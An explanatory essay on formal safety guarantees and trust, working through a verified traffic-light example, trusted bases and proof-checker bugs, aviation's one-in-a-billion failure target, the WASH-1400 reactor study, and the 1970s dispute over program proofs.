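# How formal safety guarantees affect public and institutional trust

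## What a formal guarantee says and what it leaves to trust

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, given stated assumptions. Computer scientists have pursued such proofs since the 1960s and now have them for a few compilers, operating-system cores and cryptographic libraries. Some researchers want to extend the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to demonstrate safety with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

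Formal guarantees are appealing partly because few people can inspect a reactor, an autopilot or an AI system for themselves, and a proof seems like something they could trust instead. How much they can trust it depends on exactly what it proves. A pair of traffic lights illustrates the difficulty.

### A junction with two lamps

Suppose two roads cross, one running north–south and the other east–west, and a controller sets a lamp on each road to red or green. The residents' first demand is that the junction never show green both ways. Written precisely, this demand is a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the specification is that the two lamps are never green at the same time. This example is common in the field. *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL* (2016), a paper on turning mathematical models into working code, uses a version in which the lights for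 cars and pedestrians must never be green together.

The controller starts with both lamps red and makes one move at a time. It may turn a lamp red at any time, but it may turn a lamp green only while the other is red. The specification is that both lamps are never green at once, and the proof that the controller meets it is by induction. The specification holds at the start because both lamps are red. If it holds before a move, it also holds afterward, because turning a lamp red cannot produce two greens and a lamp can turn green only while the other is red. The specification therefore holds after any number of moves.

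Residents want to avoid collisions, but the argument so far does not cover cars. A proof about cars needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. A simple one assumes that each lamp shows the colour the controller sets, that drivers enter the junction only on green, and that every car clears the junction within *c* seconds of entering it. The new specification is that cars from the two roads are never in the junction together.

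The controller described above fails it. A car can enter in the last instant of green, its lamp can turn red, and the other lamp can turn green a moment later with the car still in the middle. The fix is to keep both lamps red for at least *s* seconds between green on one road and green on the other, where *s* is no smaller than *c*. The proof is that a car entering at time *a* enters on green, so the other road cannot get its green before *a* + *s*, and the car is out by *a* + *c*, which is no later than *a* + *s*.

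Anyone can check a short proof by eye, but proofs about real programs are far longer, and Chlipala (2018) points out in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that people are unreliable judges of mathematical arguments on paper. The usual remedy is a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The checker can be small because it needs only a short list of axioms and rules, and it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof.

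### Every case in the model, some cases in the street

Without a proof, the town could test the lights by installing them and watching. De Moura (2025), the chief designer of the proof checker Lean, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the limits of this method: "Testing can show the presence of bugs, but not their absence". The induction covers every sequence of traffic, whereas a month without a double green covers only the sequences that occurred that month.

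Tests can still support an estimate of the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, because if failures come at random, a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without failing. The chance of a run without failures falls to 5 per cent at about three million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate may no longer hold if conditions change, for instance if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars.

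A change in drivers would also undermine the junction proof, because it relies on an assumption about them. That assumption is at least written down, so people can dispute it. Unlike any proof, testing has the advantage of using the real lamps, wiring and lorries.

In *Specification and Verification of Distributed Embedded Systems*, Ölveczky and Meseguer (2010) specified and verified the traffic lights for a junction of realistic complexity, working from requirements that the aerospace company Lockheed Martin wrote without their input. Four devices, one for cars and one for pedestrians in each direction, ran the lights by exchanging messages, with no central controller. Any device could fail at any time, and an approaching emergency vehicle turned all the lights red. Ölveczky and Meseguer modelled this system and ran a model checker, a program that searches the states the model can reach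 from a given start. If the search covers every such state, it amounts to a proof. The runs with reported times took between 148 and 212 seconds each. One of them proved that, with no failures or emergencies, a pedestrian who arrives at the north–south crossing always gets to walk within 15 units of time. When they checked a limit of 14, the program found a counterexample. Testing would probably not have found the limit so exactly.

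### The trusted base

A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. At the junction, this includes the specification, the world model, the match between the model and the box on the pole, and the proof checker.

Specifications can contain ordinary mistakes. Lockheed Martin wanted a car light to turn green, roughly, only when vehicles were waiting for it, and wanted no pedestrian to wait more than five minutes. Ölveczky and Meseguer noticed that these requirements conflict, because if no car ever comes in the pedestrian's direction, the light for that direction may never change. They changed the rule so that waiting pedestrians count too.

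The finished model has other gaps. Its formula for collisions treats a pedestrian as walking while the pedestrian light is green or blinking, and a car as driving while its light is green. A slow pedestrian who is only halfway across when the light turns red no longer counts as walking. When a device breaks down, the pedestrian lights go dark and the car lights blink, so nobody counts as walking or driving, and the formula is true whatever happens in the road. These gaps are not mistakes in the proof. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the most thorough proofs of any working software, caution that proofs establish what people have stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

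Chlipala is more hopeful about specifications. He argues that almost any theorem about a program's output, even a modest one, rules out buffer overflows, which are faults that let an attacker overwrite memory. He concedes that such a theorem does not protect against behaviour that the specification omits. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, leaked secrets through the timing of processor operations, which few specifications had covered.

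A proof about a model applies to a real machine only if the model's assumptions hold there. Ölveczky and Meseguer assume that messages between the lights arrive instantly, which seems fair when lights change over seconds and networks lag by milliseconds. Hardware faults are a worse problem, because their theorem doesn't cover a lamp that disobeys its controller undetected, such as when a relay sticks on green. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank list of such dependencies for a real product. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as advertised. If a cosmic ray flips a bit of memory, the proof's predictions no longer hold. The developers reasonably regard the list as a strength, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few short pieces instead of reading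 many thousands of lines, but the reviewer still has to read those pieces. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that "verified" does not mean free of bugs, and that people apply the word to anything from "this program never divides by zero" to a proof of a program's entire behaviour.

The proof checker can fail too. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the checker can settle only the first. Even the manual's strictest procedure requires trust in, among other things, the soundness of Lean's logic, the code that implements it, and the absence of human error in the theorem's statement. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of a failure in that code in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz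 conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix one hour after his report. *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, an entry in OSV's public database of software faults, documents a comparable flaw in another checker, where a consistency test that a user switched off for one part of a file stayed off afterwards.

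seL4's developers consider a checker error much less likely to cause trouble than a bad assumption about code or hardware. The Lean episode does not overturn that judgement, though it is worth noticing that a disproof of Collatz was bound to attract scrutiny. A false theorem about a traffic light would attract much less.

Combining proofs can shrink the trusted base. If one team proves a processor correct and another proves a program that runs on it, Chlipala explains, the description of the interface between them no longer has to be trusted, because a serious mistake there would make the combined proof fail. But he says that something always has to be taken on trust.

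### One theorem, many products

The junction theorem covers every controller that keeps both lamps red for at least *c* seconds between greens. A formal guarantee that covers every system meeting certain design conditions is called a class guarantee. One proof serves many products, but somebody still has to show that each product meets the conditions. Suppose cars clear a junction in three seconds, loaded lorries from a nearby quarry take seven, and the installer sets the pause to four. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover this junction, which is dangerous because the pause is too short for the lorries.

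Each run of a model checker covers only the parameter values it starts from, though readers can easily mistake a set of runs for a guarantee about a whole class of designs. Ölveczky and Meseguer present their traffic light work as the verification of a product family. Their design has ten parameters, including the choice of American or European light sequences, the length of the yellow phase and the time a pedestrian needs to cross. But each run uses particular values, such as two units of time for crossing the street and one for yellow. A town that chose other values would have to run the checks again, unless someone first proved a theorem for the whole range. The values matter in practice, as Ölveczky and Meseguer complain that the lights in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, seem to require pedestrians to move faster than an Olympic sprinter.

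### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can change without the other. A proof may lead engineers to build a safer junction without changing any driver's opinion of it. Drivers may also think better of a junction because there is a certificate on the pole, even though the signals work as before. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system or institution is. Good evidence does not ensure this match. For example, a town engineer who relied on a sound proof and a careful but mistaken survey of clearance times would have good reasons to trust an unsafe junction.

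Many philosophers would hesitate to say that anyone trusts a traffic light, rather than relies on it. When an alarm clock breaks, the people who relied on it are disappointed but not betrayed. The distinction is useful here because a trusted base depends on the people who wrote the specification, measured the lorries and wired the lamps, and those people can betray others' trust.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", but that trust is necessary because all guarantees are incomplete. The BBC text of the lecture has a blunter version: "Guarantees are useless unless they lead to a trusted source". Both points apply to the junction. The proof settles whether the rules permit a double green, so nobody needs to trust the controller's designer about that,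 but we all still need to trust whoever vouches for the trusted base.

Whose trust is at stake also matters. Public trust is people's willingness to accept a technology, or those who oversee it, without checking for themselves. Institutional trust is the willingness of regulators, insurers, buyers or other states to act on someone else's assurance. Philosophers often use "institutional trust" to mean the public's trust in institutions, which counts here as public trust. Institutional trust tends to leave a record, such as a licence, a premium or a contract, while public trust is harder to observe. O'Neill notes that people tell pollsters they mistrust companies and professions they still rely on every day, and that their behaviour is poor evidence either way when they cannot opt out, as most people cannot with a junction.

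### How a proof could change anyone's mind

The most direct way for people to come to trust a guarantee is to understand it. A resident reads the specification and the assumptions, follows the proof or at least accepts the checker's verdict on it, and concludes that the junction is safe. This is feasible for a junction with two lamps but much harder for an operating system. Even a reader who could never follow the proof might still understand the theorem and question an assumption, such as whether lorries really clear the junction in time. The danger is that people hear "proved safe" and ignore the assumptions.

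People can also rely on experts who have checked the guarantee, without following the mathematics themselves. They then have to judge the experts without sharing their expertise, a problem that O'Neill (2009) raises about medicine and biotechnology in *The quest for trustworthiness*. A logician may be right about the proof but know nothing about the equipment, and experts may work for the company that sells it.

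The public may also never see the guarantee. A regulator accepts it as grounds for a licence, an insurer lowers a premium, or a city buys the traffic lights, and people cross the road because they trust the regulator or the city. These institutions can also accept other kinds of assurance instead of proofs, such as calculated accident rates for aircraft and reactors, or safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. This works only if the institutions can tell a strong guarantee from a weak one and the public trusts them. More checking may not produce that trust. O'Neill observes that reports of mistrust grew in the years when Britain subjected its professions to ever more audit and control, though she offers this as a suggestive coincidence and doubts that people had really stopped trusting.

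A guarantee could in principle raise warranted trust by any of these routes, or produce confidence that the proof does not support. To learn which routes have worked, and when, we need to look at what regulators, courts, buyers and the public did when presented with a guarantee.

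## Calculated safety for aircraft and reactors, 1950s to 1980s

Regulators accepted calculated failure rates for aircraft and nuclear reactors well before anyone offered them proofs about software. A failure rate is a weaker assurance than a formal guarantee, because it only estimates how often the system will fail. The reasoning is similar, though, in that engineers start from assumptions about the parts and use probability to reach a conclusion about the whole that would take far too long to test. Like a proof, the calculation has a trusted base, which includes the failure rates of the parts and the list of ways the system can fail.

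### One failure in a billion hours

According to *System Design Analysis* (1982), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the agency for years judged aircraft systems by a "single fault" rule. An aircraft had to survive any one failure, along with any failures already hidden in the system or caused by the first. In 1970, as systems grew more complex and flights came to depend on them more, the agency began to require manufacturers to consider combinations of failures as well. No aircraft can survive every combination of failures, so regulators needed a way to decide which combinations were too unlikely to matter.

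British regulators had worked out a number in the 1960s, for the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a successor to the 1982 circular, retraces their reasoning. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and they estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. The systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, so together they could cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the budget. A failure condition here is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever faults produce it.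 The whole derivation fits on one line:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) acknowledged in *System Design and Analysis* that the figure of a hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each just met its target, its systems would cause three severe accidents per ten million hours, and none of the 300 individual calculations would reveal the problem.

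The FAA adopted the number in 1982, calling a failure condition with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody needs to expect it ever to happen unless engineering judgement suggests otherwise. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to fly a billion hours.

The figure covers less than people often assume. It does not apply to individual components, and a design in which one failure could destroy the aircraft is unacceptable however rare that failure might be. The JAA left software out of the calculation because they saw no feasible way to estimate how many errors remain in a program. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' mistakes. It also says that its probabilities are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that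 the failure can occur. The regulators never meant to trust the number alone. Under the 1982 FAA circular, the calculations supplement the judgement of the agency's own pilots and engineers, and this is still the official position.

### Multiplying small numbers

Nobody knows how to build a single hydraulic system that fails only once in a billion hours. Engineers reach the target by installing several systems where one would do, a practice called redundancy. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to get dependable results from computers built from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Downer, a sociologist of technology, points out that redundancy also let engineers demonstrate far higher reliability on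 paper than they could show in a laboratory.

If failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour. The chance of losing all three in that hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹, so three fairly ordinary systems together meet the target.

This assumes that all three were working when the hour began. Consider a main unit and an idle backup, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. If both work at the start, the chance of losing both within the hour is one in a hundred million. But if mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, then about 5 per cent of the time it will be broken without anyone knowing. The chance of losing both in a given hour is then about five in a million, 500 times higher. Regulators therefore make some maintenance checks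 a binding part of an aircraft's approval. Downer describes a case from 1995, when the FAA criticised the rudder control on Boeing's 737 because its rarely used backup could fail silently and leave the aircraft one fault from disaster.

The multiplication also assumes that no single event, which engineers call a common cause, disables all the systems at once. If such an event happens once in a million hours, the aircraft loses all its hydraulics about a thousand times as often as the target permits, and adding a fourth or fifth system exposed to the same event would not help.

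On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean lost all four engines within minutes. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine. Downer reports that the industry considered a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The cause was volcanic ash, which nobody had considered. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended below the ash cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

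In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps, power sources and reservoirs of fluid. The crew improvised some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and saved some of the 285 passengers. Downer quotes the industry's earlier view that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would rule out a triple hydraulic failure. The JAA use the same phrase in their test for when engineers may disregard a single failure. Expert judgement was supposed to catch failures that the calculations did not cover, but it failed to anticipate this one.

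The FAA now warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and calls for separate studies of it, including a zone-by-zone search of the aircraft for equipment that one event could damage together. Such a search would probably catch three hydraulic lines within reach of one engine. It is less clear that it would have caught volcanic ash, since someone has to think of ash first.

### Fault trees and event trees

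Reactor designers had long worked without probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes their approach as conservative and qualitative. They picked a set of severe accidents, called design basis accidents, and showed that the plant could withstand them. This did not show what would happen in a worse accident or how likely one was. WASH-740, a 1957 government study, estimated that the worst case could kill about 3,400 people, but there was no sound way to calculate the odds, and the industry spent years looking for one.

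Engineers eventually calculated safety with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree works backwards from an event that engineers want to avoid to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the event requires several independent failures, their probabilities are multiplied, but if any one failure is enough, the probabilities roughly add. An event tree works forwards from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.

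This example uses invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 100. Both send water through the same valve, which sticks shut one time in 10,000. The fault tree for "no water reaches the core" therefore has two branches. Both pumps fail with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, and the valve sticks with the same probability, so cooling fails about twice in every 10,000 times it is needed. If cooling fails, the core melts, and radioactive material then escapes from the containment building one time in ten.

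The event tree multiplies the probabilities along each path. The chance of a large release in a given year is 1/1,000 × 2/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 50 million. Suppose the engineers had overlooked that both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. Cooling would then fail about 12 times in 10,000 demands instead of 2, and the chance of a large release would be about one in 8 million a year.

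| Outcome of a pipe break | Pumps on separate power | Pumps on shared power |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment holds | once in 5.6 million reactor-years | once in 930,000 |
| Core melts, radioactive release | once in 50 million reactor-years | once in 8.3 million |

One missing line in the diagram changed the answer sixfold, although the arithmetic was right both times. None of the inputs in the first version is rarer than one in 10,000. Engineers could plausibly estimate most of them from experience with pumps and valves, but no one has experience of 50 million reactor-years.

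### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, commissioned the first full calculation of this kind from a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. According to the NRC's own account, officials wanted the study to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely.

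The Reactor Safety Study analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a hundred. This resembles a guarantee for a whole class of products, but without a check that each plant meets the guarantee's conditions. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that most such accidents would do little harm outside the plant.

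Most people who read any of the Reactor Safety Study read the executive summary, which answered questions such as whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb. It also compared the risk from reactors with everyday risks. In a given year, an American had about a one in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident and a one in five billion chance of being killed outright by an accident at any of a hundred reactors. The regulator's staff had found such comparisons reasonable. Muntzing, the director of regulation, agreed in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a letter to Rasmussen, that the risk was very low and smaller than most others people face, although his staff thought the study optimistic about some of the consequences.

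Outside critics were much harsher, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported on 7 September 1978. It approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly.

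On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It also said it did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), its secretary passed on instructions for staff to send the Lewis report and the new policy statement to every known recipient of the study, and never again to distribute the study without both.

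The NRC meant to keep the study's method but disowned its summary, a distinction that much of the audience missed. Science News' headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), did not make it. The following week, viewers of *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, heard that some of the reassurance the government had been "peddling" was unfounded, and that opponents of nuclear power had gained a psychological boost. The damage came partly from how the study had been presented. Giving people a figure of one in five billion without its uncertainty encourages them to trust it completely, and they have little reason to keep any of that trust once its publisher withdraws support for it.

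In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), the NRC's chairman still argued from experience, telling a House subcommittee on 26 February that about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation supported the agency's approach. This was weak evidence, because even if a core melted once in every 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times as often as WASH-1400 estimated, there would be a 64 per cent chance of seeing no meltdown in 440.

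### Rescue by an accident

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society says the study regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses behind the accident. It regained that credibility among specialists, while everyone else had seen the government withdraw its reassurance in January and a reactor core melt in March. The two events were so close together that it is hard to say how much the withdrawal alone damaged trust.

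Risk assessment then gradually became part of regulation. The NRC began using its event trees to estimate how close real incidents had come to melting a core. In February 1984 it issued draft guidance on using risk assessments in its decisions, and in August 1986 it adopted safety goals. One goal was that, for someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a five in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit comes to about five in ten million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

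In 1986 the NRC adopted as official policy the comparison with everyday risks that had caused so much trouble in the summary of WASH-1400. The summary had used the comparison in 1975 to describe to the public how safe reactors were, but the NRC used it to set a goal for how safe they should be. A goal is easier to defend, because it can be sensible even when nobody can measure precisely whether a plant meets it. The NRC also kept its existing engineering rules, which a plant still had to meet however low its calculated risk.

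### Why the aircraft figures held up

The safety record of airliners suggests that their critical systems really do fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, regards this as astonishing. To make something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers must foresee the conditions that arise once in 10,000 hours. Each tenfold gain in reliability requires them to understand conditions ten times as rare, and their tests and models are bound to miss something long before they reach a billion hours. Downer therefore argues that the calculations cannot be what made airliners so reliable.

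Downer's explanation is that manufacturers learned from failure. They spent decades and a great deal of money investigating accidents and close calls to find what their models had missed. They also changed their designs slowly, and gave up or delayed promising new materials and technologies, so that what they had learned from one aircraft still applied to the next. None of this appears in a calculation of 10⁻⁹, and Downer doubts that rules could fully specify it. For instance, it takes judgement to decide how different a design must be before it counts as new.

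Aviation also has enough traffic to learn from. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so each year's accident record tests the original budget for all systems together, one severe accident per ten million hours. The target for each failure condition is harder to check, because at 50 million hours a year the world fleet, which contains many different designs, takes twenty years to fly a billion hours. The record therefore supports the overall budget much better than it supports any single calculation. The FAA's defence of the numbers is close to Downer's view. It has left them unchanged since Concorde because the safety that aircraft have achieved in service, through fail-safe design and a mix of judgement and calculation, remains acceptable.

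By the same reasoning, the figure should be trusted less for a new kind of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities. These aircraft lack a long service record and a settled design, so at first the figure would be based almost entirely on calculation.

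Learning from failure depends on people being willing to report it and on someone being free to say who was at fault. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Under international rules dating from 1951, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

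Reports of near misses took longer to organise. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, and without their reports the scheme could not deserve the public's trust. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. To gain pilots' trust, NASA removed the names and the FAA agreed to limit penalties for those who came forward.

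Few passengers have heard of the one-in-a-billion target. If they trust airliners because of anything they have observed, it is more likely to be the rarity of crashes and the public inquiry that follows each one. Regulators and manufacturers in several countries used the target as a common standard for deciding which designs to accept.

### What reactor figures can support

Reactors lack most of these advantages. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) examines the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American manufacturer Westinghouse and first certified by the NRC in 2005. Westinghouse calculated that a core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years and that a large release of radioactive material would occur once in 27 million. Even if all of the world's reactors, about 400, were AP1000s, they would take 6,000 years to accumulate 2.4 million reactor-years. Engineers therefore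 have to infer the rate from how they believe the plant works, and they may not learn of an error in that belief until it causes an accident.

Downer and Ramana point out that claiming a failure probability this low also means claiming near certainty about the model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis has missed something important, and that if it has, the core would melt once in 10,000 reactor-years. That possibility alone adds one in a million per year to the probability of a meltdown, more than twice Westinghouse's figure for all causes. Whatever engineers fail to understand about a reactor weakens the design as well as the prediction.

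New designs make this problem worse. The AP1000's emergency cooling relies on gravity and convection instead of powered pumps, which avoids the risk of pumps losing power. But the industry had decades of experience with pumps and very little with this kind of cooling. Downer and Ramana describe the design as safer in theory, but with less experience to support that theory.

Defenders of reactor risk assessment can concede much of this and still argue that the overall figure was never the most valuable result. A fault tree shows which valve or power supply matters most, and that ranking can be right even when the total is wrong. The Lewis group found that WASH-1400 overstated the certainty of its total, but the accident at Three Mile Island supported the report's emphasis on small leaks and human error. The data for individual pumps and valves do come from experience. Regulators also need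 some way to decide about new reactors. The older method, in which experts chose which accidents to consider, depended on judgement at least as much and made that judgement harder to inspect.

The historical record supports the defenders somewhat more than Downer and Ramana suggest. They write that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. That is fair for later, more reassuring figures like the AP1000's, but the discrepancy with WASH-1400's 1975 estimate is smaller. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, about five times the rate WASH-1400 estimated, or about three times if Fukushima counts as a single accident. This is not a bad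 result for a first attempt that was based on two American plants and is applied here to designs as different as Chernobyl's.

The defence is weaker when institutions rely on the total itself. Downer and Ramana argue that regulators use the total to treat the worst accidents as hypothetical and leave them out of emergency plans and decisions about where to build. In the United States, they write, evacuation zones and stockpiles of medicine are sized for minor leaks. Courts have also given the regulator's conclusions great weight. In 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, the operator of Vermont Yankee, a plant of similar design, sued Vermont because the state wanted to close it on safety grounds. The NRC had just renewed the plant's licence for 20 years. An appeals court sided with the operator in 2013. According to Downer and Ramana, it ruled that a state could not overrule the NRC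 on reactor safety. The operator later closed the plant because it was losing money.

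## The dispute over program proofs, 1969 to 2001

The target of one failure in a billion hours never covered software. Some computer scientists hoped to make software dependable without estimating failure rates, by proving that a program met its specification. Tony Hoare, then at Queen's University Belfast, set out rules for such proofs in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). His reasons were practical. Programmers tested programs by trying them on examples, which often took more than half the time spent on a project, and an error they missed could destroy a spacecraft or even start a war.

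### A proof about division

Hoare wrote his claims in the form P {Q} R, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. His example was a program that divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction, where both are whole numbers and neither is negative:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

To divide 17 by 5, the program sets the remainder *r* to 17 and the quotient *q* to 0. It then subtracts 5 three times, adding 1 to *q* each time, and stops with a remainder of 2 and a quotient of 3. The triple for this program is:

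true {program} x = r + y × q and r < y

The "true" at the front means that the claim requires nothing special of *x* and *y*. The proof works by showing that x = r + y × q holds every time the program is about to test whether to subtract again. It holds at the start, when *r* equals *x* and *q* is zero. Each pass through the loop replaces *r* with r − y and *q* with 1 + q, so the right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (1 + q). That simplifies to r + y × q, which already equalled *x*. The loop ends only when r < y. The same kind of induction showed that the two traffic lights could never both be green. Hoare's formal version takes 12 lines, each justified by an axiom or rule, and he admitted it was tedious.

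If *y* is zero, subtracting it never makes *r* smaller, so the program runs forever. The triple is still true, because it describes only what happens if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules could not show that a program terminates, and he called the theorem necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A buyer who heard only that the division program was "proved" would probably not guess that it hangs when the divisor is zero.

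Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove a program, its compiler and its hardware correct. They could then predict the program's results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He expected such proofs to be difficult even for excellent programmers, and thought they might work only for simple designs.

### Why mathematicians believe proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that the verifiers had misunderstood why anyone believes a theorem. In their account, a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem, and the rest comes from what other mathematicians do with it. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues and, if they find it plausible, writes it up for referees. Readers who accept it put it in their own words, use it in other proofs and extend it to more general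 cases. This process tends to expose errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

They argued that proofs about programs get no such treatment because these proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so nobody would reuse or repair it, and the programmer would have to take the verdict on faith.

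They also objected that a customer's wishes start out informal, so no proof can cover the step from those wishes to a formal specification. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 rates of pay. And since changing one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think that a proof of one version would help with the next.

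De Millo and colleagues also worried that designers who believed a proof might remove the safeguards they had added in case they were wrong, which would make any failure much worse. They called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. One research language is weak evidence for a general tendency, but aircraft regulators guarded against something similar with their rule on single failures.

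### Checkers instead of readers

The journal printed letters in response under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. In one, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that mathematicians cannot settle the matter by voting. De Millo and colleagues could have accepted this, since they were writing about what gives people confidence in a theorem, not what makes it true.

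One of De Millo and colleagues' own examples is a bigger problem for their argument. An American team and a Japanese team of mathematicians had announced contradictory results about the same object, so at least one proof was wrong. They exchanged proofs, and neither team could find a mistake in the other's. A third team then produced another proof that agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues used the example to show that a proof alone doesn't settle much, but it also shows that expert readers can miss an error they have every incentive to find. A mechanical check of each step would have found the error, if anyone had been able to write out both proofs in full.

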